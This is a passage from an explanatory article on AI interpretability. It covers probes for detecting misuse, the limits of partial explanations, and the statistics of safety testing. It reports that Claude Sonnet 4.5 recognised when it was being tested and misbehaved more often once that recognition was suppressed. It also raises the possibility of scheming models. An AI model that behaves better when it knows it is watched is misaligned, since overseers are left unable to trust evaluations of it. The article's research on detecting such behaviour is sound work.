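Gao replied within days, defending the ambitious goal. He argues that behaviour alone may not distinguish a trustworthy model from a scheming one, and he compares full understanding to a debugger that lets a programmer look inside a running program. He also thinks that knowledge of how networks work is more likely to carry over to future models than a collection of useful tricks. He argues that ambitious research can measure its progress, because researchers can delete everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the network still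 performs the task.

A pragmatic researcher risks finding a probe that works on every available test without knowing what it detects, whereas an ambitious one risks perfecting explanations of tasks as small as closing a quotation mark while larger models go unexplained.

By January 2026, Google had applied the pragmatic approach to a product, its Gemini models. János Kramár and colleagues described probes the company had developed to detect misuse of the models, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short conversations often failed on long ones, so the researchers had to design new kinds.

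### What a partial description can support

Researchers don't need to understand a whole network to change one behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic researchers testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 found patterns of activity linked to the model recognising that it was being tested. Suppressing some of these patterns made the model misbehave more often in certain tests. The patterns therefore affected its behaviour, and the ordinary tests had probably made it look somewhat safer than it was.

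A partial description can also reveal a failure in advance, as with the nested lists, because one faulty mechanism is enough to cause a mistake. To rule out every failure, researchers would have to know that nothing they had left out could cause one. They checked this in the modular-addition network by deleting everything except the five frequencies, which did no harm on any of the 12,769 inputs. A language model has too many possible inputs for such a check, and its attribution graphs contain error terms that nobody can interpret.

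Testing alone can miss rare failures. If 10,000 random tests produce no failures, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That could still mean as many as about 300,000 failures over a billion uses, and the calculation assumes that real use resembles the tests. An account of how the model usually works doesn't lower this limit, because a rare failure may come from a part of the network that is normally inactive.

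Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose, and that a guarantee needs a more precise explanation than monitoring or steering does. A probe that misses one harmful request in twenty may be worth having if other safeguards catch some of the requests it misses. An engineer who wanted a guarantee could delete everything except the explained circuit, but the remaining network could only close quotation marks.
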